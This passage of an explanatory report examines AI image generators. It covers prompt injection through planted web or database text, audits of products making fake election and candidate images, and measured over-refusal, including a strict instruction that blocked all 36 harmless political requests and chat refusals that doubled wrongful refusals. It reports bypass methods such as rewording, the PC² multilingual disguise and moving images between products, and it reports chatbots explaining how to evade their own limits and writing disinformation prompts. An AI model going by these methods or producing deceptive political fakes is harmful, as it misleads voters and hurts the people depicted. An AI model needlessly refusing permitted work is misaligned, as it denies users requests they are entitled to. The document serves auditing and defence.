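The closest experiment to the full route concerns music. In *Mental Damage*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a system that takes a vague request for music, looks up descriptions of similar pieces, and uses them to write a fuller prompt for a music generator. They added a few misleading descriptions to the database and left the user's request, the search model and the generator unchanged.

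The music moved substantially closer to what the attacker wanted but still matched the user's request about as well as before, so a listener might have no reason to suspect anything. The experiment covers every step from planted text to finished music. A chat model follows much the same steps when it looks something up and writes an image prompt, which makes the image version of the attack more plausible.

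The music system was a laboratory setup in which the attacker could write directly to the database. A page on the open web has to compete with many others, and a commercial chatbot adds a chat model and several filters that the laboratory setup lacked. Any of these could stop or weaken the attack.

Ordinary products now combine the parts of this route, including in the thinking mode that OpenAI describes for ChatGPT Images 2.0. A measurement of all four steps from the polling example on one product is still missing. Multiplying success rates from different studies can't replace it, because each rate comes from a different system and a different kind of attack.

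A researcher could run such a test without misleading anyone by publishing a page about an imaginary museum with made-up opening hours. The researcher would then ask a search-connected chatbot many times for an infographic about the museum and count how often those hours appeared. To test hidden instructions, a second version of the page could include a hidden request for a small green star in the corner of the picture. An otherwise identical page without the request would show how often a star appears by chance.

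Because OpenAI and xAI show developers the rewritten image prompt, the researcher could also see where an attack had failed. If the star was missing from the prompt, the search or the chat model had left it out, and if it was in the prompt but not in the picture, the generator had dropped it. The number for false facts probably matters most to the librarian, since her infographic needs information from the web even when the chat model ignores every instruction it finds there. Until someone measures it, she can check the six opening and closing times against the town's website before she prints anything.

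## How readily do these products make misleading political images?

The librarian wanted a correct infographic and risked getting a false one, but some users want a false political picture from the start, such as one of a mayor taking an envelope of cash. Journalists and campaign groups have asked image generators for such pictures since 2023 and have often got them.

A successful test shows that a product will make a misleading political image, but not that people spread such images or that the images change anyone's beliefs or vote. People often confuse these claims in an election year, although the evidence for each is very different.

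### The first tests

In October 2023, Microsoft had just switched Bing Image Creator, the free generator in its Bing search engine, to DALL·E 3. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) documented how users of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for hate speech, quickly began using it to make antisemitic propaganda, including pictures of Orthodox Jews carrying out the 9/11 attacks. That month, 254 posts on 4chan's politics forum included the tool's address.

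Bing checked the prompt, apparently against a list of words, and then checked the picture. Bellingcat found that the list blocked the best-known Nazi terms but often missed more specialised ones. Rival generators also accepted some offensive requests, but DALL·E 3 was better at drawing complicated scenes, which made the abuse more effective. Microsoft replied that it was adding safeguards. OpenAI said only that Microsoft ran its own safety measures for DALL·E 3.

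The first systematic test came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a group that campaigns against online hate and disinformation. Its researchers wrote 40 requests about that year's US presidential election, half for pictures of Donald Trump or Joe Biden in compromising situations and half for scenes of election fraud or voter intimidation. They tried every request on four tools, first in plain words and then with five reworded attempts. A tool failed a test if either round produced a picture that matched the request and that at least two of three researchers found realistic and misleading.

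The tools failed 41% of the 160 tests. The table gives the failure rates by tool and subject. DreamStudio's rate for candidates was calculated from its other two figures.

| Tool | Candidates | Voting scenes | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Microsoft Image Creator | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| DreamStudio | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0% | 55% | 28% |

ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every request for images of candidates, even after the rewording, but made misleading voting scenes more than half the time. A request for a picture of Biden is easier to filter than one for strangers throwing ballots into a dumpster, because it has to name or describe a famous person.

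A low rate of misleading images doesn't always mean strong safeguards. DreamStudio rarely refused a request, but the researchers rejected many of its images because they contained obvious errors. With a better generator and the same rules, its rate would probably have been higher.

The totals also combine plain and reworded requests, which hides a large difference between products. According to CNN, ChatGPT Plus made potentially misleading realistic pictures only after the researchers reworded their requests.

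CNN also collected the companies' replies. Stability AI, which owned DreamStudio, said it had just explicitly banned disinformation, and Midjourney's founder promised election updates soon. Microsoft pointed to a website where candidates could report deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people). OpenAI said it was working on measures such as refusing requests for pictures of real people, including candidates, though ChatGPT had already passed that half of the test.

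### OpenAI changes its rule on politicians

In the month before the 2024 US election, ChatGPT rejected an estimated 250,000 requests under the rule for pictures of Trump, Biden, Kamala Harris and the two vice-presidential candidates, according to PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Rejected 250,000 Image Generation Requests of US Election Candidates* (2024). The estimate comes from OpenAI. It counts every rejected request, so one user may have added several, and it doesn't include requests that got through.

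In March 2025, OpenAI began allowing GPT-4o to generate images of public figures. Reporters tested the new rule on Canadian party leaders during that year's election campaign, as described in CBC News' *ChatGPT now lets users create fake images of politicians. We stress-tested it*. ChatGPT refused a plain request to put Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, next to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. When the reporters rephrased their requests, however, it produced fake images of Carney and his Conservative opponent with criminal or controversial figures. It sometimes told the reporters, in effect, how to get around its restrictions.

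The products already differed widely by then. Columbia University's Tow Center later asked six image and video generators to show 15 well-known people at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Grok allowed anything, OpenAI's Sora video app was highly restrictive, and ChatGPT's GPT-4o generator accepted about half of the people. A protest is a mild subject, so the test mostly measured which people each company allowed its product to depict and tells us little about how the products handled smears.

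### NewsGuard's 20 requests

In October 2026, NewsGuard asked ChatGPT Images 2.5 for incriminating pictures of ten Democratic and ten Republican candidates for Congress. The 20 requests produced 16 false pictures. One showed a Republican Senate candidate at a party with Jeffrey Epstein, though there is no evidence that the two ever met. Infobae reports that the requests broke OpenAI's rules.

The success rate was 80%, but 20 requests are a small sample. If the product's true rate is p, the rate in a sample of n requests typically differs from it by about √(p(1 − p)/n). In roughly 95% of samples, it differs by no more than 1.96 times that amount. The 95% interval therefore contains every value of p that satisfies

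|0.80 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20)

The right-hand side is 21.6 percentage points for a true rate of 58.4% and about 12 points for a true rate of 91.9%, just enough in each case to reach 80%. The result is therefore compatible with any true rate from about 58% to 92%. If NewsGuard had sent 200 requests and got the same 80%, the interval would have been about 74% to 85%.

Even at the lower limit, the product complied more than half the time. But the interval is too wide to distinguish Images 2.5 from a product that scored, say, 65%. It also accounts only for random sampling error, not for NewsGuard's choice of candidates and scenes. A different tester might have chosen easier or harder ones.

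OpenAI replied that it prohibits using its tools to interfere in elections or discourage voting, and that it monitors and takes action against users who try. The reply covers what may happen to users afterwards, but not why the product made the pictures.

### The Brennan Center's fraud scenes

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, got a more favourable result for ChatGPT in the same month. It had first tested chatbots and image generators between February and August 2026. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven authors, about its methods.

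The researchers started from false claims that return at every US election, such as stuffed ballot boxes and rigged voting machines. They asked the major chatbots how to make convincing fake evidence, and all of them helped. They then asked for 100 prompts that would work in any image tool. Most chatbots refused, but Grok wrote the prompts, and in one run it noted that its rules did not forbid election disinformation. Every image tool then produced what Norden called "at least a decent number" of deceptive pictures or other media.

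In October the Center repeated the image tests on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) concluded in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one company had made real safety improvements. That company appears to be OpenAI, judging by the results in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes in the first round but now answered requests for fraud scenes with cartoons.

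Two products had become less strict. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible mark on its pictures, and Meta AI made a fake presidential order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Ahmed gives examples rather than success rates, so the size of these changes is unclear. The change at Meta AI could be chance, since a generator may refuse a request once and accept it the next time.

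### Why the two audits disagree about ChatGPT

The best explanation is that the testers asked for different things. NewsGuard asked for images of named candidates in compromising situations, while the Brennan Center asked for images that looked like evidence of election fraud, mostly involving people nobody would recognise.

OpenAI treats pictures of election interference differently from smears of candidates. In May 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would draw pictures in a cartoon style if they showed election interference or might discourage people from voting. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026) quotes the announcement and describes how a reporter tried to get a realistic picture of ballot stuffing and twice got an illustration. A fake picture of a candidate at a party with a sex offender is a smear, but it doesn't show election interference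 or discourage voting, so the cartoon rule wouldn't obviously apply.

Infobae suggests a second possible reason. NewsGuard tested OpenAI's newest generator, whereas the Brennan Center used the standard version of ChatGPT. Separating the two explanations would require sending both sets of requests to the same version on the same day. Another useful test would combine the two kinds of request by asking for a named candidate stuffing a ballot box, which falls under the cartoon rule and is also a smear.

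Since 2024, ChatGPT's main weakness has shifted from voting scenes to pictures of candidates. In the first systematic test, it blocked all 20 candidate requests, even after rewording, but produced misleading pictures for 11 of the 20 voting scenes. In NewsGuard's 2026 test, it made 16 of 20 candidate pictures when asked plainly and drew the fraud scenes as cartoons. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in the candidate results, since zero out of 20 suggests a true rate below about 16%, and the lower limit for NewsGuard's result is 58%. The two tests used different requests and judges, but OpenAI's rule change in March 2025 probably accounts for much of the difference.

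A single score for "political images" can therefore mislead. A product might score well because the tester chose the subject its provider had worked on most recently.

### What plain requests imply

NewsGuard made its requests directly, without a disguise, a planted web page or a long conversation. If a product makes a false picture when a user simply asks for it, defences against prompt injection won't stop that user. A jailbreak also adds little in that case, as Choi and colleagues found with Nano Banana Pro.

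A false picture can get through for different reasons, and they need different remedies:

- The provider has no rule against the picture. Grok's remark about election disinformation points to this gap, and a better filter wouldn't close it, because the filter would have no rule to enforce.
- The provider has a rule but doesn't enforce it well. NewsGuard's 16 pictures fit this case, and the remedy is a filter that recognises the forbidden combination of person and situation.
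- The provider enforces the rule against plain requests, and the user disguises the request. ChatGPT Plus failed in this way in 2024, and here resistance to jailbreaks does matter.

A tester who starts with elaborate jailbreaks could mistake a missing safeguard for one that was bypassed. Sending the plain request first takes a minute and shows whether the product blocks it.

Users can also get around a partial refusal by taking the image to another product. Ahmed describes a generator that drew a scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters, so the picture no longer suggested fraud. Another company's product put the ballots back on request. In a different test, one version of ChatGPT would make a fake government memo only with a label marking it as fictional, and a faster version removed the label. OpenAI has since fixed this. By October, the faster version drew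 the memo as a cartoon and the slower one refused the request.

Norden told Hendrix that the generators sometimes added government seals and real officials without being asked, which made the fake pictures more convincing. Image generators commonly fill in details that the user leaves out.

The companies' public rules for the 2026 midterms were uneven when *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared them in June. OpenAI prohibited deceptive uses and mass-produced campaign messages. Google's elections page covered deceptive advertising and manipulated media, but not how Google would keep people from making deceptive pictures with Gemini or Nano Banana. Anthropic had less to address because it offers no image generator.

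Shortly before the vote, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were working to prevent misleading deepfakes, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). More than a dozen AI firms had signed an accord against deceptive election content in February 2024, but Norden told Hendrix that its website seemed to have disappeared and that he knew of no recent reports on the companies' compliance.

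### Do people spread such pictures?

NewsGuard identified 30 viral falsehoods about the 2026 midterms that had circulated since February, and people had used AI-made pictures to support seven of them (23%), according to Infobae. The count includes only falsehoods that went viral, so it doesn't show how many fake pictures attracted no attention.

One fake image that circulated in June supposedly showed a California voter stuffing a ballot box. PolitiFact found Gemini's logo still visible in the corner and misspelt words on the box. Whoever posted the image had not cropped out the logo, which suggests that some people who spread these pictures make little effort.

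Such pictures spread more easily during breaking news, because people want to see an event that few cameras recorded. After a Border Patrol agent shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, an AI-made picture falsely showed him kneeling with a pistol pointed at his head. Mainstream news media and at least one member of Congress shared it, according to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*.

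Campaigns also make and spread AI pictures. In May 2026, Senator John Cornyn's campaign sent Texans a mailer with realistic AI images of his Republican rival, Ken Paxton, enjoying himself with prominent Democrats. Straight Arrow's *The AI campaign season is here* describes images of Paxton eating ice cream with one and cycling with another.

Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks US political advertising, reported that about $80 million had been spent on almost 170 AI-made advertisements in an article published by Salon on 6 October, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026). Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80% of the advertisements. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) gave the project's count later that month as 220 advertisements and $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024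 election cycle. After the vote, the estimate was at least $187 million.

These totals show how common AI has become in campaigns, but not how much of its use was deceptive. The count includes obvious jokes and advertisements that used AI only to improve the picture. It also misses some uses, because campaigns often don't disclose them and coders have to recognise them by eye. The figures also don't show how many of the advertisements were made with chatbots.

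Some older figures make the growth look faster than it could have been. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that fact-checks mentioning AI on the social network X rose by an average of 130% a month between January 2023 and January 2024. If the number had grown that much every month, it would have been about 22,000 times higher after a year. A few months with very low starting numbers probably pushed up the average.

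#### State-backed influence operations

OpenAI looks for organised propaganda among its own users. In October 2024 it reported disrupting more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, none of which had gone viral with election content. After the US vote, it said it had found no covert operation targeting the result that had gone viral or built a lasting audience using its products, according to Investor.bg's *ChatGPT е отказала над 250 хил. заявки за генериране на изображения*.

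Microsoft's threat analysts came to a similar view in an August 2024 report, writing that nearly all the groups they followed had tried AI content but that many had since gone back to other techniques. Jackson and Conroy quote the report in *Apocalypse later?*, their review of that year's elections.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 invented news stories in real publications around the world. The operators had used ChatGPT to write the articles and to create the seven fictitious reporters credited with them. The chatbot's main contribution was believable text, which didn't require false photographs.

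These reports are useful because the companies can see accounts and prompts that outsiders can't. But each company sees only its own products, and an operator who runs an open model on a private computer won't appear in anybody's report. The companies also have an interest in announcing that they caught an operation before it did much harm.

### Do the pictures change beliefs or votes?

The closest experiment on belief used articles instead of pictures. Before the 2024 US election, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology recruited 4,293 registered voters and assigned each one a false rumour about voting. Participants then read a persuasive article promoting the rumour, adapted from a real Breitbart article. Those who had received no warning became an average of 0.43 points more confident in the rumour on a 10-point scale, according to WashU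 (2026). Those who had first read a short AI-written article warning them about the rumour became slightly less confident in it.

An average shift of 0.43 is small, but it could mean that every reader moved a little or that one in ten moved by more than four points. The second possibility would matter more in a close race. The figure measures how confident readers were in a rumour just after reading, and a change in belief may not change how they vote.

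A picture could have a larger effect than an article because it looks like direct evidence and takes only a second to absorb. The Center for Countering Digital Hate cites research suggesting that people are more likely to see and remember a false claim when it comes with a picture. But the effect could also be smaller, since a picture contains no argument and many viewers now suspect that images are AI-generated. To test this, an experiment would have to show some voters a false claim with a generated picture and others the claim alone, then compare their beliefs a week later.

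Without such an experiment, people have drawn conclusions from election results. After the 2026 midterms, political analysts and strategists said that AI-made advertisements didn't move voters in any memorable way, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). More than 90% of the money behind these ads had supported Republicans, many of whom lost. But Thomas Massie, a Kentucky congressman who lost his primary, said that an AI video of him checking into a hotel with two Democratic congresswomen had been "very effective on the Boomers".

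Neither opinion is strong evidence. Candidates lose for many reasons, and those who are behind may be more willing to try a risky advertisement, which would make AI look less effective than it is. Massie has an obvious reason to blame a fake video for his defeat.

The evidence from 2024 also suggests small effects. Jackson and Conroy found that few deepfakes had the impact observers had feared and that people mostly treated them as memes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases of political AI content from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, according to Reason's *AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections* (2025).

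Narayanan and Kapoor argue that successful misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, so a more polished fake adds little. This is a good reason to doubt that a single picture swings an election, but it's less reassuring about large numbers of pictures. A national party can easily spend a few hundred dollars on fakes. That cost might stop someone who wants to smear twenty school board candidates, but a chatbot could make all twenty pictures in an afternoon.

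Rules that have since changed may also partly explain the calm of the 2024 election. PolitiFact's look back at that election listed OpenAI's block on pictures of real people among the precautions companies had taken. ChatGPT no longer has that block, so 2024 may not be a reliable guide to later elections.

False pictures can do harm without changing a vote. They give people a reason to dismiss real ones, as when Trump falsely claimed in August 2024 that Harris had used AI to invent a rally crowd that thousands of people had seen. A fake can also hurt the person it shows, such as a mayor who wins her election comfortably but still has to explain the picture to her children.

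### The case for satire and political comment

A provider could avoid most of these problems by refusing to draw any politician, as OpenAI once did, but that would also block people making political cartoons or history lessons. OpenAI told CBC News that it had relaxed its rule to give people more creative freedom and to allow satire and political commentary. Public figures who object can opt out.

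Some US state laws make similar allowances. By July 2026, 31 states had laws on election deepfakes, and Michigan's and Oregon's exempt satire and parody (Jenkins, 2026, *State AI deepfake laws face first big test in 2026 midterm elections*). People still disagree about what these laws should allow. A former congressional candidate in Oregon, under investigation for unlabelled videos of an opponent, called the state's law unconstitutional. The maker of a parody video of Harris sued over California's law, arguing that it censored free speech.

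Satire also has a practical defence, since much of it fools nobody. A 2026 Republican advertisement showed four left-wing politicians dressed as ancient Greeks inside a Trojan horse, plotting to take over Michigan. A filter that blocked it for showing recognisable politicians would not have protected anyone from a false belief.

A picture labeled as satire can still deceive people. The hotel video of Massie carried a notice saying it was satirical and made with AI, and he still thinks it lost him votes. Pictures also lose their context as people copy them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate traced a fake picture of Trump at a cookout to an account that identified itself as parody only in its profile. Other accounts also posted the picture. One post carried a fact-check, but two earlier ones did not, and one of those reached 369,500 views.

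A provider can't know where a picture will end up, but it can decide how realistic to make it. A satirist usually needs the audience to recognise the politician and get the joke, and a drawing is enough for that. Someone forging evidence of a bribe needs the picture to pass for a photograph. A rule that allowed the mayor and her envelope only as a cartoon would therefore hinder the forger much more than the satirist. OpenAI already has such a rule for scenes of election fraud, but NewsGuard's 16 pictures suggest that the rule doesn't yet protect the candidates themselves.

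## How well do filters and prompt rewriting work, and what do they block by mistake?

A provider can try to stop a harmful image when the request arrives, when the chat model rewrites it, while the generator is making the image, or after the image is finished. Safeguards at each stage check different information, so they miss different attacks and block different harmless requests.

### What each safeguard has to go on

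A word list is fast and costs little to run, and an engineer can easily see why it blocked something, but it can't separate harmless uses of a word from harmful ones. In March 2025, OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o allowed hateful symbols in a critical, educational or neutral context, so a museum could use one to illustrate a leaflet about the 1930s. A word list containing that symbol's name would block the museum's request.

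A language-model classifier evaluates the meaning of the whole request. Many classifiers produce a score, and the provider chooses the score at which to block. A stricter filter catches more forbidden requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Li and colleagues faced the same tradeoff with a model that evaluated whether words on a sign had changed the rest of a picture. Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the share of real cases it found from 82.1% to 87.2%, but reduced the share of its flags that were correct from 97.4% to 95.4%.

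Prompt rewriting can turn a forbidden request into a permitted one, so the user still gets a picture. It can also change something an honest user wanted to keep. In March 2025, a year after Gemini's problems with historical scenes, OpenAI published a test of whether its products changed people's ethnicity when the prompt made that ethnicity clear, as with the US founding fathers. The pictures matched expectations in 92% of cases with DALL·E 3 and 97% with GPT-4o. The test compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how many of the errors came from rewriting.

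A developer can also change the generator itself, by training it not to produce forbidden subjects or by adjusting its calculations while it produces an image. These changes still apply when a customer sends a prompt straight to the generator, with no chat model in between. However, Li and colleagues cite attacks that recover concepts developers had tried to erase.

An output filter checks the finished picture regardless of how the user worded the request, but a picture rarely contains the facts needed to show that it is false.

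### How OpenAI's checks overlap

OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 shows how much the separate checks contribute. The company generated pictures from prompts written to produce forbidden content. Another model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide which ones broke the rules. It then measured whether the prompt check and the image check would have stopped those pictures.

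| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The image check did better than the prompt check in both modes, which makes sense because some forbidden content appears only once the generator has drawn the picture. In instant mode, the prompt check still caught 60 of the 87 pictures that the image check missed.

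Two checks help most when they fail on different pictures. If the failures in instant mode had been independent, both checks would have missed 12.7% × 22.8%, or 2.9%, of the forbidden pictures. The actual share was 3.9%, so each check was somewhat more likely to miss a picture that the other missed.

Thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden pictures than instant mode because OpenAI had trained it to turn bad requests into acceptable ones. This is the best evidence in the card that rewriting works. The checks caught a smaller share of the forbidden pictures that thinking mode still made, probably because rewriting had already dealt with the obvious cases. About 0.9% of the pictures in instant mode and 0.8% in thinking mode were forbidden and would have reached the user.

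These results depend on the model that judged the pictures. If it fails to recognise a politician or a gesture, it will count a forbidden picture as safe, and the filter's mistake won't appear in the figures. The results also depend on the choice of prompts. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0 again as a baseline for its later Images 2.5 card, it found a failure rate of 1.64%, nearly twice the earlier figure.

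The Images 2.5 card also divides its results by subject. For political prompts, the failure rate was 0.35% and 0.71% for the two versions of the new model, and 1.06% for Images 2.0. These percentages imply that one, two and three forbidden pictures got through, respectively, in a set of 282 prompts. Neither new version failed on the extremism prompts, but there seem to have been only 39 of them, so the true failure rate could be as high as 9%.

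OpenAI's low failure rates for political pictures are hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's test, in which 20 plain requests to the same product produced 16 false pictures. OpenAI counts compromising pictures of real people separately, but the failure rate for those was also only about 1.6%. The company's judging model may have passed pictures that NewsGuard's staff would have called false, since a picture of a candidate at a party looks safe to anyone who doesn't know that the party never happened.

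### Testing defences against PC²

Choi and colleagues tested several defences against PC², their attack for making fake political images. The attack exploits the fact that filters judge political content differently across languages. One defence translates the whole request into the language most closely tied to the politician before the filter checks it. Another has a model inspect the finished picture. In the version of the paper that Help Net Security covered, they also tested a strict written instruction to the chat model.

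| Defence | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.25% | 68.33% | 76.25% |
| Translation | 18.33% | 14.17% | 18.33% |
| Translation and picture inspection | 11.67% | – | – |
| Strict instruction | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Translation stopped most of the attacks because it put the scattered parts of the request into one language. It failed in the remaining cases because PC² also describes people and symbols instead of naming them, and translating a description doesn't add the name. The filter still has to identify the person from the description, as it would with a disguised request in English.

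#### Inspecting the picture

Choi and colleagues tested four open-source image checkers on 207 political fakes and 207 harmless pictures of politicians. Three of the checkers were classifiers built to find sexual or otherwise unsuitable pictures. Two of these caught less than 15% of the fakes, even when allowed to flag 5% of the harmless pictures. The third caught about 15% of the fakes when allowed to flag 1% of the harmless pictures.

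The fourth checker, LlavaGuard, can follow a written policy. With its standard policy, it caught 33 of the 207 fakes and flagged none of the harmless pictures. Most of the 33 contained something obviously alarming, such as a tank or a Nazi flag. The researchers then added a category, with detailed criteria, for politically sensitive pictures of real people. With the expanded policy, LlavaGuard caught 99 fakes (47.8%) and flagged one harmless picture.

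That is a large gain for a change that required no retraining, but LlavaGuard still missed 108 fakes. It often described a head of state as just a man in a suit, tended to pass pictures with non-English lettering, and treated slogans about disputed territory as statements of fact without checking whether the politician held that view. A larger model might recognise more faces and languages, but to judge the slogans it would also need up-to-date knowledge of what each politician had said.

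With both defences in place, translation reduced the number of successful attacks on GPT-4o from 207 to 44, and the picture check stopped another 16. The remaining 28 are 11.67% of the 240 requests, which the paper's abstract gives as 11%. The picture check alone would have left 108 successful attacks, or 45%.

These figures may overstate how well the combined defence works, because PC² was designed before that defence existed. An attacker who knew about the translation step could look for disguises that survive it, just as the researchers tuned PC² to get past ChatGPT's filters. The translation tests also counted only attacks, so they don't measure how many harmless requests the step would block or garble. A provider would need to test both before deploying it.

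#### The strict instruction

The strict instruction forbade the chat model from making realistic pictures of real people if the request involved extremist symbols, misinformation or damage to someone's reputation. It stopped every attack on all three chat models. But when the researchers sent 36 harmless political requests, such as one for a politician holding their own country's flag, GPT-4o rejected all 36, GPT-5.1 rejected 32 and GPT-5 rejected 22.

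The instruction's wording probably explains much of this. It defined misinformation as showing a person doing something they had not done. Taken literally, that covers almost any generated picture of a real person, because even a politician who has often held the national flag never held it in that exact scene. A provider could limit the definition to acts that would damage the person or mislead voters, but the chat model would then have to judge which acts would do so, which is difficult.

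Direct prompt injection might override the instruction itself. PC² was not designed to do that, so the perfect score is also weak evidence of how well the instruction would resist such an attack.

### Masking the words on a sign

None of these defences addresses rendered-text leakage, which added an unrequested dog to the poster with the "Bring your dog" banner. Prompt rewriting doesn't reliably help either, because it has to leave the banner's words as the user typed them.

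Li and colleagues propose a change inside the generator. An image model such as FLUX-2-dev converts the prompt into numerical codes called tokens and divides the picture into small patches. As the model removes noise from the picture, it uses the tokens to determine what each patch should contain. The tokens for "Bring your dog" should affect only the patches where the banner goes, but they also affect the rest of the green.

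The proposed defence identifies the tokens that carry most of the phrase's meaning and weakens their effect on patches outside the lettering. It acts in the early steps of image generation, which fits the researchers' finding that the words influence the scene before they become fully legible. The researchers report that this masking reduced the transfer of unsafe meaning in FLUX-2-dev while largely preserving the lettering. They call the method preliminary, and a result from one open model may not apply to others.

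Masking changes the model's calculation partway through, so the defender needs access to the model's internals. A company that runs a poster service on OpenAI's or Google's image model only sends a prompt and receives a picture, so it can't use masking. OpenAI and Google could try masking on their own models, although those may work differently from FLUX-2-dev.

For companies without that access, Li and colleagues discuss rewriting the prompt with leakage in mind. The chat model might leave the banner's words alone and add that the green has no animals on it. This would be easy to try, but it depends on the chat model predicting what could leak. It could also remove something the organiser wanted, such as the dogs on a poster for a dog show.

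### Why a good filter blocks mostly harmless requests

Harmful requests are presumably a small minority, so most of the requests that even a fairly accurate filter blocks will be harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million image requests, of which 10,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 9,000 harmful requests and 99,900 harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the effect is general.

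| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless requests | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |

The filter blocks 108,900 requests, and only about 8% of them are harmful. If h is the share of all requests that are harmful, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks, then:

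harmful share of blocked requests = (h × c) / (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

Because so few requests are harmful, the harmful share of blocked requests depends much more on the rate of wrongful blocks than on the catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would increase that share only from 8% to 9%. Cutting wrongful blocks from 1% to 0.1% of harmless requests would increase it from 8% to 47%.

A service can reduce mistaken blocks by using a quick filter first and a slower, more careful model on whatever it flags. If the second model confirmed 95% of the flagged requests that were harmful and 10% of those that were harmless, the service would block 8,550 harmful and 9,990 harmless requests. It would miss another 450 harmful requests but spare about 90,000 harmless ones. The slower model would examine only about 1% of the traffic.

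OpenAI uses several checks, any one of which can stop a picture. This catches more forbidden content, but it also blocks more harmless requests, because each check adds its own mistakes.

In March 2025, OpenAI described a classifier that it used to recognise photographs of children, because users were not allowed to edit them. OpenAI tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test of nearly 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the children, but one in five of the images it labelled as a child showed something else, for example a young-looking adult.

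More than a quarter of the test images showed real-looking children. If 10% of actual uploads did and the error rates stayed the same, nearly half of the "child" labels would be wrong. Many people would accept that many mistakes to protect children, but they might not accept them from a filter that blocks rude pictures of politicians.

### Measured over-refusal

Over-refusal is the blocking of requests that the rules allow. A refusal that follows the rules doesn't count, even if the user dislikes it. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI chose to refuse pictures in the style of living artists, so refusing such a request was not over-refusal.

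The same document reports what happened when both the chat model and the filters could refuse requests. OpenAI used conversations in which outside testers had tried to break the rules, conversations written by a model, and text prompts meant to resemble real use.

| Test | Safe results, filters only | Safe results, with chat refusals | Allowed requests served, filters only | Allowed requests served, with chat refusals |
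|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Artificial conversations | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Realistic prompts | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

In the outside testers' conversations, chat refusals cut unsafe results by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but more than doubled the rate of wrongly refused requests, from 5.9% to 14.4%. The tradeoff was worse in the artificial conversations, where safety improved by only 0.6 percentage points and the share of allowed requests served fell by 6.9 points.

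An ordinary user would have had far fewer requests wrongly refused, because many of the allowed requests in those two sets were probably borderline. With the realistic prompts, wrongful refusals rose from 0.4% to 0.7%. Safety also improved very little on those prompts, and it isn't clear that the chat model's refusals were worthwhile there.

OpenAI's users make more than half a billion images a day, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). If each image took one request, every tenth of a percentage point in the wrongful refusal rate would mean about half a million wrongful refusals a day.

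OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report failures to stop forbidden pictures, but not how often the products wrongly refuse requests. It is mildly reassuring that with Images 2.5, OpenAI's filters blocked slightly fewer of the prompts written to cause trouble, and more of those prompts ended in a safe picture. But those prompts weren't harmless, so the result doesn't show how the product treats honest users.

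Prompt rewriting makes over-refusal harder to count. If a history teacher asks for a picture of a battlefield and gets an empty meadow, the system has technically not refused. A fair test would need a person to judge whether the picture was still useful for the lesson.

### What happens when the user tries again

An attack success rate is normally the share of test prompts that worked, not the chance that one attempt will work. The difference matters because an attacker can try again.

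Suppose a test finds that 1% of prompts produce a forbidden picture. It could be that one prompt in a hundred always works and the others never do. In that case, repeating a failed prompt is pointless. It could also be that every prompt works 1% of the time, because generators give different results on different attempts. Someone who sent the same prompt 100 times would then have a 63% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture:

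1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 = 0.63

A test that sends each prompt once cannot distinguish these cases. Some prompts probably fail nearly every time, while others are worth repeating.

In OpenAI's own test of thinking mode, the miss rate depends on whether pictures or prompts are counted. The company ran its 3,112 prompts more than once to collect enough forbidden pictures, which produced 6,944 pictures in total. Both checks missed 58 of them, or 0.8%. If each of the 58 came from a different prompt, the checks failed on 1.9% of the prompts. An attacker who kept trying might find more.

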